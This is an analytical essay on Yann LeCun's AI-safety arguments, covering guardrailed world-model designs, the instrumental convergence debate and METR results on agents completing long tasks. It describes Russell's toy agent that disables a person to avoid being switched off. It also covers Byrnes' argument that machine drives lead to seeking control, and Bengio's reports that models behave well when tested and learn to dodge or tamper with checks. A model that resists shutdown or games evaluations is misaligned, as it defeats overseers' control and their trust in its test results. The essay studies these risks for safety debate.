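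Fixing the guardrails in place causes another difficulty because the world model goes on learning. To evaluate a predicted state, a guardrail has to read the world model's internal description of it, but the model may encode "child" differently next year while the guardrail stays the same. Byrnes raised this in the comments under his post and said he was confused about how it could work. One commenter answered that "immutable" could mean "updated slowly and with great care", with the world model also learning slowly enough for people and guardrails to keep up. The commenter also suggested training other networks to translate predicted states into plain text that people could check.

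Those replies are sketches, but the design does have an advantage here, as Byrnes grants. In LeCun's machine the world model and the critic are separate, and engineers know where each one is and what it is for. They can check the predicted outcome and the critic's score for it to find out which was wrong. A language model has no such division, so it is harder to tell why it broke a rule.

### Harmless goals and harmful means

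In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that a machine would try to dominate people only if it had a motive to. In their view, humans have that motive because they are a social species, and engineers have no reason to build it into AI. The article started a public argument with several other researchers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

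Russell replied that no such motive is necessary. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes his example, a toy problem where an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off that person. The best solution includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, and Russell says this involves "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

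Suppose failing to deliver the coffee has a cost of 100, and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the agent off. Leaving the button alone has an expected cost of 1 and pressing it has a cost of 0, so the agent presses it. LeCun's remedy would be a guardrail, and in this example any penalty above 1 for pressing the button is enough. If the chance of being switched off rises to 20%, the penalty has to be above 20, so the builders should set it far higher than they expect to need.

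Russell is right about the toy problem, which is simple mathematics, but it includes no guardrails. LeCun told Ng that engineers can design objectives so that machines are submissive or obey rules that serve humanity. For that to work, the rules must cover the means the machine might find. A penalty on the button does not stop the machine from locking the kitchen door or persuading the person to go home early. The builders would do better with one general term that penalises making the machine harder for people to switch off. Nobody in the exchange had to write that term as a function of a predicted state, which would be much harder than writing a rule about distance.

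Byrnes applied Russell's point to the 2022 paper, in which LeCun suggests giving machines counterparts of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argued that a machine that dislikes an empty battery has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from the charger, and a curious one has a reason to avoid owners who would give it dull work. He said that leaving out those drives would not be enough, because a machine with a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, has similar reasons to seek control. He added that AI may need curiosity to learn at all.

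The 2019 argument seems to have changed few minds. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* found good points on both sides and much confusion.

### How far the design has come

Most of the published work has gone into the world model. In 2022 LeCun said that designing and training one was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI "over the next decades". His method for training a world model is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture.

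An ordinary video predictor generates every pixel of the next frame, though most of those pixels are unpredictable and unimportant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate other cars but not the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. A JEPA turns one stretch of video, x, and the next, y, into shorter descriptions, sₓ and s_y, which can omit details such as the leaves. It learns to predict s_y from sₓ.

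If the network gives every video the same description, its predictions are always perfect but useless, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent it, training rewards both accurate prediction and descriptions that keep as much information as possible about x and y. Another variable, z, represents whatever about the future cannot be determined from the past. Training minimizes the information in z so that the network cannot put the whole answer there.

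LeCun also wants to stack these models. A high-level model might predict that a cook making crêpes will mix batter and then fry it, while a low-level model would predict how the cook's hand will move in the next fraction of a second. The high-level plan would set goals for the level below, and both levels would have guardrails.

He prefers video to text partly because there is so much more of it. His Harvard slides estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the text that a large language model trains on. (A byte of video is not worth a byte of text, since one second of a kitchen looks much like the next.)

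The results LeCun showed at Harvard were mainly about perception. Two early systems, I-JEPA for images and V-JEPA for video, recognised objects and actions better than methods that reconstruct pixels. In 2025, Meta's researchers used a successor, V-JEPA 2, to plan movements for robot arms, which is closer to what the 2022 paper describes. In the Harvard lecture, the guardrails appear only in diagrams.

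In December 2025 LeCun and several future colleagues published VL-JEPA, which connects video to language. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it has 1.6 billion parameters, reportedly matches the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images, and needs 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT did not consider matching those models a feat in itself, and the reduction in computation is the more interesting result.

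By the summer of 2026 the evidence was mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new preprints from LeCun's circle supported the JEPA approach but showed that current models were still brittle. On 29 October LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study claiming that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026).

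If that claim holds up, it matters for safety too, because a guardrail can only be as good as the predictions it checks. But the claim is about how well a machine represents the world. Accuracy at recognising actions in a video does not show whether a guardrail would keep a capable machine within its limits when someone is trying to get it past them.

### Meta, AMI Labs and the timetable

LeCun spent years arguing against language models while working at Meta, which was building them. In the Harvard lecture he showed a slide promoting Llama 2, Meta's language model, shortly before the slide on which he called such models doomed. In the summer of 2025 Meta gathered its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and focused mainly on building stronger language models. In November LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

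His new company, AMI Labs, has its headquarters in Paris. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that investors valued the company at 3.5 billion dollars before they invested. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. LeMagIT observed at the time that the company had no product or research results, and that the founders had raised nearly twice the 500 million euros they first planned.

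AMI Labs aims at industry and healthcare, where a machine that misjudges the physical world can do serious damage. One of its first partners is Nabla, a French company that makes software for doctors. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the company begins with fundamental research and is not the kind of start-up that releases a product in three months. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's head of world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans in public, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

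This position is respectable for a young research company, but it gives little support to the replacement reply. In 2023, LeCun predicted that developers would soon abandon language models. More than three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI were still releasing new ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (2026), counts among that autumn's strongest systems. LeCun's prediction was always hard to reconcile with his 2022 paper, in which he wrote of decades.

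LeCun could answer that the reply is about AI with human-level intelligence, which he thinks language models will never reach, so there is still time. That answer works only if AI below human level can't do serious harm, but breaking into computers may not require human-level intelligence.

The new design also isn't aimed at coding and mathematics, where language models are strongest. AMI Labs could succeed completely in factories and hospitals while language models continued to write the world's software and test its networks. Even for conversation, LeCun's Harvard slides describe a system that plans its answer in an abstract form and then uses an autoregressive language model to put it into words. The planner's guardrails would apply to the plan, and someone would still have to make sure that the words matched it.

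So by November 2026, the replacement was not coming soon enough to make the control of language models unimportant. The design may still turn out to be easier to control, because its cost functions are explicit and people can inspect its predictions, but this remains a hope because AMI Labs has yet to build the machines. Until then, the safety of the AI people use depends on that AI being too weak to do much harm, or on someone containing it.

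## 2023 to 2025: the reply that present models are too weak to be dangerous

LeCun has argued since early 2023 that current AI is too weak to do much harm. That April, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told Andrew Ng that people mistake fluent language for intelligence and that these systems understand the world only superficially. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while engineers had yet to build a fully self-driving car. He had no doubt that machines would equal people within a few decades, but he thought it was too early to discuss their safety, which he compared to discussing seat belts for a car that doesn't exist.

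The seat-belt comparison suits human-level AI, which nobody had built, but not GPT-4, which was already in public use and which LeCun agreed was hard to control. To be calm about GPT-4, he needed the separate claim that it couldn't do much damage.

### From the Munk Debate to Adam Brown

On 22 June 2023, nine days after his remarks in Paris, LeCun took part in a public debate in Toronto. *Munk Dialogue on AI* (Munk Debates, 2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against the motion, which Yoshua Bengio and MIT professor Max Tegmark supported. In an interview recorded before the debate and published by The Hub, LeCun told the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, that it was hard enough to keep the best current system running for an hour without a crash. He said such systems were not going to take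 over the world, "at least not anytime soon".

During the debate, LeCun compared the risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), an account by von Wendt, a critic of LeCun. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. GPT-4's weakness cannot justify such a low figure, because the motion covered all AI research, including work on far stronger systems. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, but the change means little because the voting system broke down and the audience voted by email afterwards.

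Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, put the reply more crudely a month later. He told BBC radio on 19 July that many warnings of catastrophe were about models that don't exist yet, and that the ones Meta was releasing fell far short of those. "In fact, in many ways they're quite stupid," he said, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). The headline of Taylor's *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually* (2023) left out "in many ways", which matters because a model that is stupid in many ways can still be dangerous. By November, Fortune (2023) was reporting the remark as being about ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

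In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he called the idea "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. Since he expects AI to surpass people, he must have meant that smart AI will be safe. That claim depends on the new design, not on the weakness of today's models.

LeCun again argued that present models are too weak to be dangerous in a December 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. According to the summary in The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, he said that AI systems would be dangerous only if they became autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan.

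### The argument as three premises

Put together, these statements make an argument with three premises:

1. An AI system can do serious harm only if it can plan and act on its own.
2. Language models can't do this.
3. Making them larger and training them on more data won't change that.

If the first two premises are true, today's language models are not a serious danger. The third extends that conclusion to the models of the next few years. LeCun stated the second premise to Ng, saying that language models "can't really plan at all" and only reproduce plans they have stored. In the same conversation he said that simply scaling them up, even with images and other data added, would not produce human intelligence. This is close to the third premise but not the same, since an AI might become dangerous well short of human intelligence.

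The second premise combines planning and autonomy, which should be kept apart. Planning is an ability that a model either has or lacks, whereas autonomy depends mostly on how people use the model. Without any new architecture, a programmer can write a short loop that runs a model's output as commands on a computer, feeds the results back to the model and repeats, with nobody checking in between. In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that everybody in AI was talking about systems that act in the world (Brown University, 2026). He thought them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", but companies were giving them autonomy anyway.

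Stored plans can also be enough to do harm. An intruder who knows only published methods can break into the network of a hospital that hasn't installed last year's security updates. If a language model can recall those methods and adapt them slightly, it may be dangerous even though LeCun wouldn't call this planning.

The first premise is more plausible for larger harms. It is hard to see how a program that cannot plan could wipe out humanity, and LeCun was usually answering people who feared that. The premise is much weaker for an attack on a hospital, and weaker still if a person is directing the attack.

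### Too weak now, or too weak in principle

The third premise extends the reply from a claim that language models are too weak now to a claim that they are too weak in principle, because something in the way they work keeps them from planning well at any size. LeCun moves easily between these two claims. Both imply that a model already on sale is too weak to be dangerous, but only the second implies that the next model will be too.

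| | Too weak now | Too weak in principle |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger model | Could be dangerous, so someone has to test it | Still can't plan, though it knows more |
| Long tasks unlike any in training | Success may rise with each generation | Success stays low |
| How long the reassurance lasts | Until the next model | As long as developers use the same architecture |

Testers could write a set of long tasks, keep them secret and give them to three successive models. Completion rates of 5%, 20% and 50% would count against the claim about principle, while rates of 5%, 6% and 6% would support it. The tasks have to be secret because a model that has trained on similar ones might succeed by recalling a plan, which LeCun already says it can do.

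His reasons for the stronger claim are mostly about how these models learn and what they learn from. A child picks up intuitive physics in a few months, while a language model reads far more than any person could and still struggles with basic physical tasks. This shows that the model learns very inefficiently, but an inefficient learner can still become skilled enough to write working malicious software, even if learning how takes thousands of years' worth of reading.

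LeCun told Brown that predicting one token at a time works for language, which has a finite list of words, but fails for video, where the possible futures are endless. That may well be why language models make poor robots. But commands typed into a computer are also made from a finite list of symbols, so the argument gives no reason to think language models would be bad at attacking a network.

In Geneva in July 2025, LeCun said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) also reports his objection that they use a fixed amount of computation for every response. This is roughly right for each token, but a model that reasons in writing can use more computation on a harder problem by producing more tokens. A program around the model can also save the model's notes to a file and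 add them to its input later. This is a clumsy kind of memory, but it may be good enough for many jobs.

Brown disputed the third premise by arguing that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems not in their training data. He also said that researchers had found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed, and he saw no sign that improvement was levelling off. The Olympiad result is evidence against the idea that these models only retrieve stored answers, since a proof needs many steps that fit together. It is weaker evidence that they can plan in the real world, where an action can fail for reasons that aren't in the problem statement.

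The claim about principle is also hard to test because LeCun no longer counts some improved systems as pure language models. If a model stops counting as one whenever its planning improves, nothing can refute the claim, but the claim also offers no reassurance about the products companies sell.

### A person can do the planning

Suppose someone can manage nine of the ten steps in an attack they want to carry out. A model that can explain the tenth step makes the attack possible, even if it can do nothing else. The person supplies the motive, the plan and the persistence, so the model does not need to plan or act autonomously. The first premise does not account for this case.

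Mitchell, who was on LeCun's side in Toronto, told Griffiths that misuse by a bad actor was the only plausible existential scenario, though she didn't believe in it. She thought that society has many layers of protection and that AI would not make existing threats uniquely worse. She was right to judge misuse by how much a model adds to existing threats, but that can change with each model.

LeCun gave Griffiths a different answer, that bad actors have always used technology, but the good people are more numerous and better funded and will have more powerful AI. His example was the removal of violent content and hate speech from social media. He told TIME that Facebook's systems had automatically detected about 25% of hate speech five years earlier, and that the proportion taken down automatically was 95% by the previous year.

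LeCun's argument that defenders will have better AI assumes that AI is strong enough to matter, so it differs from the reply that present models are too weak to be dangerous. Defenders have a big advantage on a social network, because the company owns the network and can scan every post. A hospital is in a worse position, because it has to close every way in and an attacker needs only one. The defenders would also be relying on the kind of AI that LeCun says nobody can control. His answer may still be right in many fields, but it has to be checked in each one, and we would still need to ask how capable the models are.

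### When does the reply lapse?

Anyone who argues that present language models are too weak to be dangerous needs to say what result would show that this is no longer true. For example, a model might take over a well-defended company network without human help in a test, or beginners with a model might succeed at a dangerous laboratory task that beginners without it cannot do.

Griffiths asked LeCun what he would need to see to become concerned, and LeCun did not name anything. He talked about his old friend Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently decided that human-level AI was much closer than he had thought. LeCun said he disagreed with Hinton about whether intelligent systems would want to dominate.

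Someone in Ng's audience asked LeCun what would make a pause a good idea. He said that if a small trial of a product revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product, but nobody should ban research. This rule is sensible for most products, but it takes effect only after harm has happened, so it works only if the first harm is small.

In a post quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he also wrote that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before it could reach human level, and that "We are nowhere near that." This milestone may help outsiders judge how close AI is to human-level intelligence, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a language model can write code, which a cat can't, even though it understands the physical world far less well than a cat does.

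His dated predictions are about when language models will be replaced. He bet Griffiths that autoregressive language models would disappear within five years, or by June 2028. Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025) reports that at Davos in January 2025 he expected better systems to replace them in three to five years, so by 2030 at the latest. These predictions can be proved wrong, which is to his credit, but they don't set a limit on how capable the models can safely become in the meantime.

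LeCun would probably say that a precise threshold is unnecessary because people will stop if they have to. He told Griffiths that if people can't find a way to make AI safe, they won't build it, and gave the example of the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which engineers abandoned as too dangerous. But the danger of a nuclear reactor in every garage was obvious before anyone sold one. Companies began selling language models before any such danger was obvious, and if the models become dangerous, it will be through gradual improvement in a product that people already depend on. To stop in time, people would need some agreement about what counts as too dangerous.

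### What this means for open weights

A company that keeps a trained model's parameters, also called its weights, on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, which is known as releasing open weights, anyone can download a copy and run it without those controls. Anyone with the right skills can also fine-tune the copy again so that it complies with requests the original refused.

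LeCun's two claims matter most when a model's weights are published. If fine-tuning can't secure a model while its maker controls it, it is even less likely to do so once strangers have the weights, and nobody can contain the copies. Safety then depends on the model's weakness and on society's defences against people who misuse it. So the safest argument for publishing a model is that it can't do much, and that has to stay true for as long as the copies exist.

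Clegg's case for releasing Llama 2, Meta's language model, began with this argument. He added that 350 people had tested the model over several months, that it was safer than any other available on the internet, and that other organisations were releasing models all the time. Wendy Hall, a co-chair of the British government's AI review, had compared the release to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb, which Clegg called "complete hyperbole". He was surely right about Llama 2. But testing shows how a model behaves as released, and users can change that behaviour afterwards.

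LeCun defended the policy to TIME by saying that open models had been around for several years and nobody had seen them cause massive disinformation, cyberattacks or the design of lethal pathogens. He compared them with the printing press, whose benefits outweighed the harm of the lies that people printed. This record is good evidence about the models people had used up to then but, like any evidence from weak models, it is of little use for judging strong ones.

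LeCun's other reasons for openness don't depend on present models being weak. He thinks that people will soon do everything digital through AI, so a handful of companies should not control it, and that open research speeds up progress by involving more people. Asked in July 2025 whether openness helps rivals such as China, he answered, "They’ll still get access—just with a delay," as Observer reported. That is a fair argument against expecting secrecy to last, but a delay is still useful if hospitals and software companies can use it to repair their systems.

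Ng unintentionally gave one of the better arguments against releasing a capable model when he contrasted AI with dangerous viruses. He said that even a powerful government can't call back an escaped virus, but it can order a company to shut down its servers. Published weights are like the virus in this respect, since no government can find and delete every copy, yet Ng praised Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in the same conversation. LeCun's aviation comparison has the same problem, because authorities can ground an airliner after a crash while engineers look for the fault, but Meta can't withdraw a model that other people have downloaded.

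A released model may not stay as weak as it was, because other developers build on it. Observer notes that Llama's architecture contributed to the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that launched a powerful language model in early 2025.

By the end of 2025 Meta was becoming more cautious about openness. The Decoder described its strategy as increasingly focused on closed, competitive language models, in tension with LeCun's views. The change shows that Meta was less committed to open release than LeCun was, but not that it had come to think its models dangerous, because a company has commercial reasons to keep a strong model to itself.

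### Bengio's contrary conclusion

Yoshua Bengio accepts much of the case against language models and concludes that people should be alarmed. In Toronto in 2023, his view of the systems of the time was close to LeCun's. He told Griffiths that he did not think GPT-4 was "dangerous by itself". He described such models as impulsive machines that blurt out answers, and said they lacked what he calls System 2, the slow, deliberate thinking people use to reason and plan.

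He disagreed with LeCun about how to respond to that fact. He said the missing ingredients might take decades to find or only a few years, and that many people were looking for them. Since society takes a long time to prepare for anything, he would start work on safety now in either case. He also emphasised misuse, and thought it almost certain that someone would use very powerful AI to cause a catastrophe once it was easy to get.

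By late 2026, Yoshua Bengio was saying that companies don't really know how to deal with AI that does things that are bad for people (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early and putting speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and clever ones might tamper with them. He said that models already behave well when they know someone is testing them.

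Bengio is now co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit working on a different training method, one meant to avoid reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to collect its reward without doing what people wanted. He wants an AI to resemble a driver who believes that God is always watching and so has no reason to look for gaps between speed detectors. The comparison makes the goal clear, but not how to train a machine to meet it. Until someone works that out, he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

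Bengio does not accept the strongest form of LeCun's first claim, that no amount of fine-tuning will make language models controllable and only a new architecture will. He blames the way companies train their models and hopes that better training will help. Both agree that present methods don't produce AI that people can trust.

LeCun and Bengio disagree most about the third premise. LeCun is confident that language models will stay too weak to be dangerous until a controllable design replaces them. Bengio has never counted on that, and the events of 2026 made him expect trouble sooner. They also disagree about misuse, but LeCun could concede much of Bengio's case on it and still think the damage would be limited.

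On the third premise, LeCun told Griffiths that he doesn't believe scaling up autoregressive language models will lead to human-level intelligence. But if it did, he said, "those systems will be intrinsically unsafe".

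## 2025 and 2026: what long tasks showed about accumulating errors

In 2023 people argued about LeCun's formula mostly from principle, with a few experiments on small models. Since then METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has published results on about 200 tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Other researchers have made a single task longer until the model fails.

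### Time horizons and half-lives

METR's tasks come from programming, computer security, machine learning and general reasoning. METR timed skilled people on many of them and estimated the times for the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, used these times to define an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person an hour, though it may need only a few minutes for them. METR (2026) warns that the horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, not how long it can work alone.

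METR typically gives each agent eight attempts at every task and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford noticed that a simpler curve fits about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

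P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is its 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive element, because every further T minutes of work halves the chance of success. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones and the agent has to get through all of them. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

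This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If e is the chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, then (1 − e)ᵗ equals 2^(−t/T) when 1 − e = 2^(−1/T). If T is 60 minutes, e is 1.15%.

But the two versions of e measure different things. Ord's e covers only failures that cause the whole task to fail. An agent that writes a faulty program, reads the error message and fixes the fault has not failed, so his e already allows for self-correction. Success can therefore fall exponentially with task length even if the model recovers from most of its wrong tokens.

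METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in Kwa's study of March 2025. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the leader a year later. With those horizons, Ord's formula gives these chances of success.

| Agent | 50% horizon | Failure rate per minute of human work | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
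|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 1.15% | 50% | 0.4% | practically 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 0.10% | 94% | 63% | 10% |

On these figures, the chance of success still decays as tasks get longer, as LeCun said it would, and Opus 4.6 would fail nine in ten tasks that take a week's work. But the failure rate fell by a factor of twelve in a year, and the best agent of March 2026 would usually finish a task that the best agent of March 2025 had almost no chance of finishing. For his argument to hold, LeCun needed a reason why e could not fall very far, and so far it has fallen quickly.

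The 12-hour figure is uncertain. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would give it a 46% chance of completing an 8-hour task. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the suite that take 8 hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the range from one to four hours, where the best agents of 2025 were, contained only 14 samples. These are good reasons not to trust the second digit of any horizon, but even 46% is more than a hundred times 0.4%.

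### Too many failures on short tasks

Ord's formula can be wrong about other success rates even when T is right. Setting 2^(−t/T) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, so the formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it predicts 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a failure rate of 6%, but the fitted rate was 20%.

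In an announcement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR describes Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes as similar to past models and a little below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. LeCun's complaint is about reliability, which on this evidence improved much more slowly than the 50% horizon.

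One possible cause is that agents fail mostly near the start of a task, for example because they misunderstand it, and run less risk once they are past that. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

When κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people, who rarely fail late in a task if they understood it at the beginning. Ord accepted Hamilton's finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026) and gave up his assumption of a constant rate.

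The new curve doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5 either. With κ at 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. A horizon of 27 minutes would require a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was much like those for other agents. Ord said he was "pretty puzzled" by this.

A second possibility is that the tasks differ and the risk within each one is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half the tasks, which suit it well, and 30 minutes on the other half, which don't. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, where Ord's formula would give 31. The risk seems to fall with length because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are ones that suit it. Ord mentioned this effect in a 2025 footnote.

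Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve cannot distinguish these explanations, however much data goes into it, and proposes a test that might. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two attempts at a task of length t carry the same total risk as one attempt at a task of length 2t. The share of 30-minute tasks passed on both of two attempts should then equal the share of 60-minute tasks passed on a single attempt. If risk falls during a task, the first share should be lower than the second, and if risk rises, it should be higher.

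In METR's data, Zhao found no agent for which double passes were clearly rarer. For the five strongest agents in the older set they were clearly more common, which would fit the build-up of errors that LeCun feared. Nine of the ten strongest agents in the newer set showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed doing. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on longer. If longer tasks are also harder in kind, the same pattern appears without any build-up of errors. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and that the data cannot verify the assumptions. I would not treat this as evidence that agents get worse as they go, but it does undo the opposite conclusion, which Hamilton and Ord drew from the curve alone.

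Measurement error may account for some of the gap. METR's curve has to start near 100% success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail those tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also lower the 80% horizon, and METR reckons that one in five of these estimates is wrong by a factor of more than four. Using other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowers their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both maximum corrections applied to Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes and its 50% horizon 188 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to Ord's 0.32. Both probably don't apply in full, so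 measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The data don't establish how long a task agents can complete at the success rates most serious work requires. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord estimates that the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter on Hamilton's curve than on METR's. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of 10 minutes, while a κ of 0.6 gives 37 seconds.

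### Stretching one task

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways besides length, so a cleaner experiment lengthens the task while keeping its kind the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this over 10,664 runs and compared three shapes of decline: a constant proportional loss per step (as in LeCun's formula), a straight line, and a sudden drop. The constant proportional loss fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed. The kind of task affected the decline almost as much as the choice of model.

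So LeCun had the shape of the curve roughly right for many tasks. This result doesn't settle the argument about κ, because none of the three curves had a gradually falling risk.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by giving models the plan and all the knowledge that a long task required, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed when simple tasks got longer, partly because they made more mistakes when the text in front of them already contained their own mistakes. Researchers had measured the same problem in GPT-2 years earlier, and making models larger had not fixed it alone.

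Letting the models reason in writing before they answered did reduce the effect, and let them carry out much longer tasks in one go. This counts against LeCun's formula, because written reasoning adds many tokens. If every token carried the same risk of a fatal error, the extra tokens should have made success less likely.

LeCun used the formula to show that small errors ruin long answers, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it also makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. On a test of single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.5% looks like diminishing returns, but it doubles the length of the work the agent can do.

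### A million steps without an error

The most direct challenge to LeCun's "doomed" claim is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson and colleagues. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With enough discs, the puzzle takes over a million moves. A model with a 1% error rate would probably fail within the first hundred or so moves.

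Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into the smallest possible steps and had language models vote on each one. They also discarded answers that showed signs of trouble ("red-flagging") to reduce mistakes shared by several voters. The system made every move correctly.

Simple majority voting shows why this can work. Suppose each voter independently errs 1% of the time and all wrong voters choose the same wrong move, which is the worst case.

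| Votes per step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99% |

LeCun's formula holds in every row of the table. Voting changes only e, which becomes about 800,000 times smaller with nine times the computation. All the voters were still language models that write one token at a time.

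The method's main assumption is that the voters' errors are independent. If all the voters misread a position in the same way, a thousand votes won't help. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because a known procedure solves it and every move is small and exact. Very little office work is like that. LeCun could add that people divided the task into steps, so they supplied the planning that he says language models lack. That's true, but his formula was about errors in writing, and in this case engineers were able to get around that problem.

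Arbuzov and colleagues collect other results of this kind. In one, sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points with no further training. In another, letting GPT-4 explore several branches at uncertain points raised its success at a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. They explain that slips in reasoning are outvoted because they vary from one sample to the next, whereas a gap in a model's knowledge produces the same mistake every time.

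Their paper is less convincing as a theory. It suggests that in some tasks the number of key tokens (about 9% of the text in the study they rely on most) stops growing. The main evidence is that engineers can compress a model's input by 99% with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that much of what a model reads is redundant, but it doesn't show that a long answer contains only a fixed number of decisions. They admit that nobody has measured the share of key tokens and the two error rates together on one test.

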